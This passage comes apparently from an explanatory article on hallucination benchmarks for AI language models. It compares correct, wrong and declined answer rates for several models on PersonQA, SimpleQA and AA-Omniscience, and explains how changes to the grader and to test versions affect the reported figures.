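In the same system card, o1 had an accuracy of 47% on SimpleQA, as it did on PersonQA. But its hallucination rate was 44% on SimpleQA and 16% on PersonQA, so it guessed instead of declining far more often on SimpleQA. Perhaps o1 had learned to decline more questions about private individuals, or perhaps the names in PersonQA were easier to recognise as unfamiliar. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has not published the questions. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, could find no further details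 of PersonQA, and doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved the dozens of headlines about OpenAI's new models hallucinating more.

### AA-Omniscience in November 2025

AA-Omniscience has results for many more companies, but it tests more than names. Its questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. Some answers are names, such as an Arkansas county or a Privy Council case, while others are facts such as the heating value of coal coke or the type of error that a line of JavaScript produces. Artificial Analysis breaks the results down by field and by programming language, so there is no separate hallucination rate for names.

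When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all questions, converted from the per-failure rates, and its last column includes the few partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
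| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at 4.8. It gave 3 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than GPT-5 but also about 18 fewer wrong ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for most uses.

The ranking varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus also led in law, software and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A test only of people's names could easily produce a different order.

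### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Comparing related models can help separate a gain in knowledge from a change in willingness to answer. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, while its accuracy was about the same.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong per attempt |
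|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 53% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 31% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of wrong answers was about 17 points lower than the older Google model's, while its rate of correct answers was only 1 point lower. If Google had made the older model decline at random until it answered as few questions as the newer one, correct answers would have fallen by about 10 points and wrong answers by about 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore good at picking which questions to decline. It may also have learned some new facts, which would have made up for correct answers lost by declining more questions.

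Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of SimpleQA Verified questions when Epoch AI gave it no instructions. It declined much more often on AA-Omniscience, which may be because that test's prompt encourages declining, though the questions also differ.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. But its net score also rose, by 7 points.

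Those changes are enough to estimate what happened to its answers. With accuracy A, per-failure hallucination rate H and net score S all written as fractions, S = A − H(1 − A), so

A = (S + H)/(1 + H)

Opus 5 scored below Claude Fable 5, which had 40 points at launch. For any net score between 30 and 40, the formula implies that Opus 5 gave 9 or 10 more correct answers per hundred questions than Opus 4.8, and 2 or 3 more wrong ones. The chance that an answer was false fell by about a percentage point.

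The 14-point rise is misleading as a summary. Opus 5 correctly answered most of the questions it newly attempted, and such gains can raise the per-failure rate. Opus 5 must have learned more facts or become better at retrieving them, unless Opus 4.8 had been declining many questions it could have answered.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1's gains and losses cancelled out. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest it had measured, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%.

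| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |

Correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points. The net score, which weighs the two equally, stayed level.

The simplest explanation is a lower threshold for answering. About half of the additional answers were right, compared with three quarters of Fable 5's answers, as would be expected if the model had started answering questions it was less sure of. New knowledge could also have contributed, but measuring how much would require a run in which both models had to answer every question.

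Both sets of figures also include fallback answers to questions that Anthropic's safety filters blocked. These answers made up 9% of the total for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, they came from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which together produced about 4% of the text across all the tests in the Intelligence Index. A change in the filters could affect a difference as small as 1.8 points.

### When the test changes and the model does not

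Fable 5's hallucination rate rose from 55% in June to 63.6% in September. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported the June rate, along with a net score of 40. By the formula above, the model answered about 61% of questions correctly and 21% wrongly in June. In September, it answered 65.4% correctly and 22.0% wrongly.

Opus 5 shifted in the same direction. The Decoder gave its hallucination rate as 50%, but Artificial Analysis later listed an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies a rate of about 62%.

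Two models' results are unlikely to have changed in the same way by chance. Artificial Analysis switched to a new grader in August, and a grader that accepted more partial or hesitant answers would raise accuracy and shrink the denominator of the per-failure rate. The new grader is probably the cause, but the firm may also have rerun the models or changed something else. Fable 5's rate moved by almost 9 points with no new model, which is as large as the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Comparing a June rate with a September rate therefore can't show which of two similar models hallucinates less.

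The change to version 1.1 in October was larger. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the easy questions and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The firm warns against comparing scores directly between versions.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% for accuracy on version 1.1, while Fable 5.1 scored 67.2% on the easier version. Accuracy probably did improve between the two models, though the exact size of the improvement is unknown.

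### The most accurate model and the most cautious ones

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis lists three settings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%.

Carbon's 4.2% hallucination rate alone doesn't show how accurate it is. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so Carbon's accuracy is at least 45%. The three settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can't be above 64. Because Carbon gives so few wrong answers, its accuracy can't be much above 66%.

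| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 45–66% | about 2% | 33–53% |

About 2% to 5% of Carbon's answers are false, compared with about 13% of Fable 5.2's, but Carbon leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gives 13 to 34 more correct answers than Carbon and about 10 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit of a right one is above a threshold somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on Carbon's true accuracy.

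LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it has only 1.7 billion parameters and probably gives few correct answers. On the older version of the test, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

### Size, reasoning effort and training

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly increased with the number of parameters among models whose developers have published their size. They also suggest that size may explain Grok 4's high accuracy at launch, since Elon Musk had said that it has 3 trillion parameters.

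A model's size helps predict how many names it will get right, but larger models were not consistently less likely to give a wrong answer when they failed. Some small models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than models of similar or greater size. Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate, 51%, was among the lowest, although it is an older model and ranks well below Kimi K2 Thinking on most tests of general ability.

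More reasoning brings small gains at the top of the range. Fable 5.2's rate of correct answers was 2 points higher at the "max" setting than at "high", and its rate of wrong answers was about 1 point lower. Opus 5 improved by about a point on each measure between "xhigh" and "max". These differences are close to the sampling error on 3,000 questions, and they don't show what happens at the lowest settings, where a model has little chance to check its first answer.

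More reasoning may also change how often a model answers. When Carbon launched, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a factual-knowledge test. Artificial Analysis now ranks Carbon just below Argon, but at Carbon's medium reasoning setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Carbon led all models on AA-Omniscience at launch, using the high setting. If Franzen's comparison also used the high setting, Carbon may answer more questions, and get more of them wrong, when it reasons for longer.

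Training seems to matter most for the balance between hallucinating and declining, although companies rarely say what they changed. A company's reputation for cautious or overconfident models can be out of date within a few releases. When AA-Omniscience came out, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Gemini 3 Pro, released days later, had a rate of 88%. A year later, Google has the two lowest rates, and Anthropic has the most accurate model, which gives a wrong answer in 57% of its failures. The test has changed, so the exact figures are hard to compare, but that can't explain why wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions for Gemini 3 Pro to about 2% for Gemini 4 Carbon.
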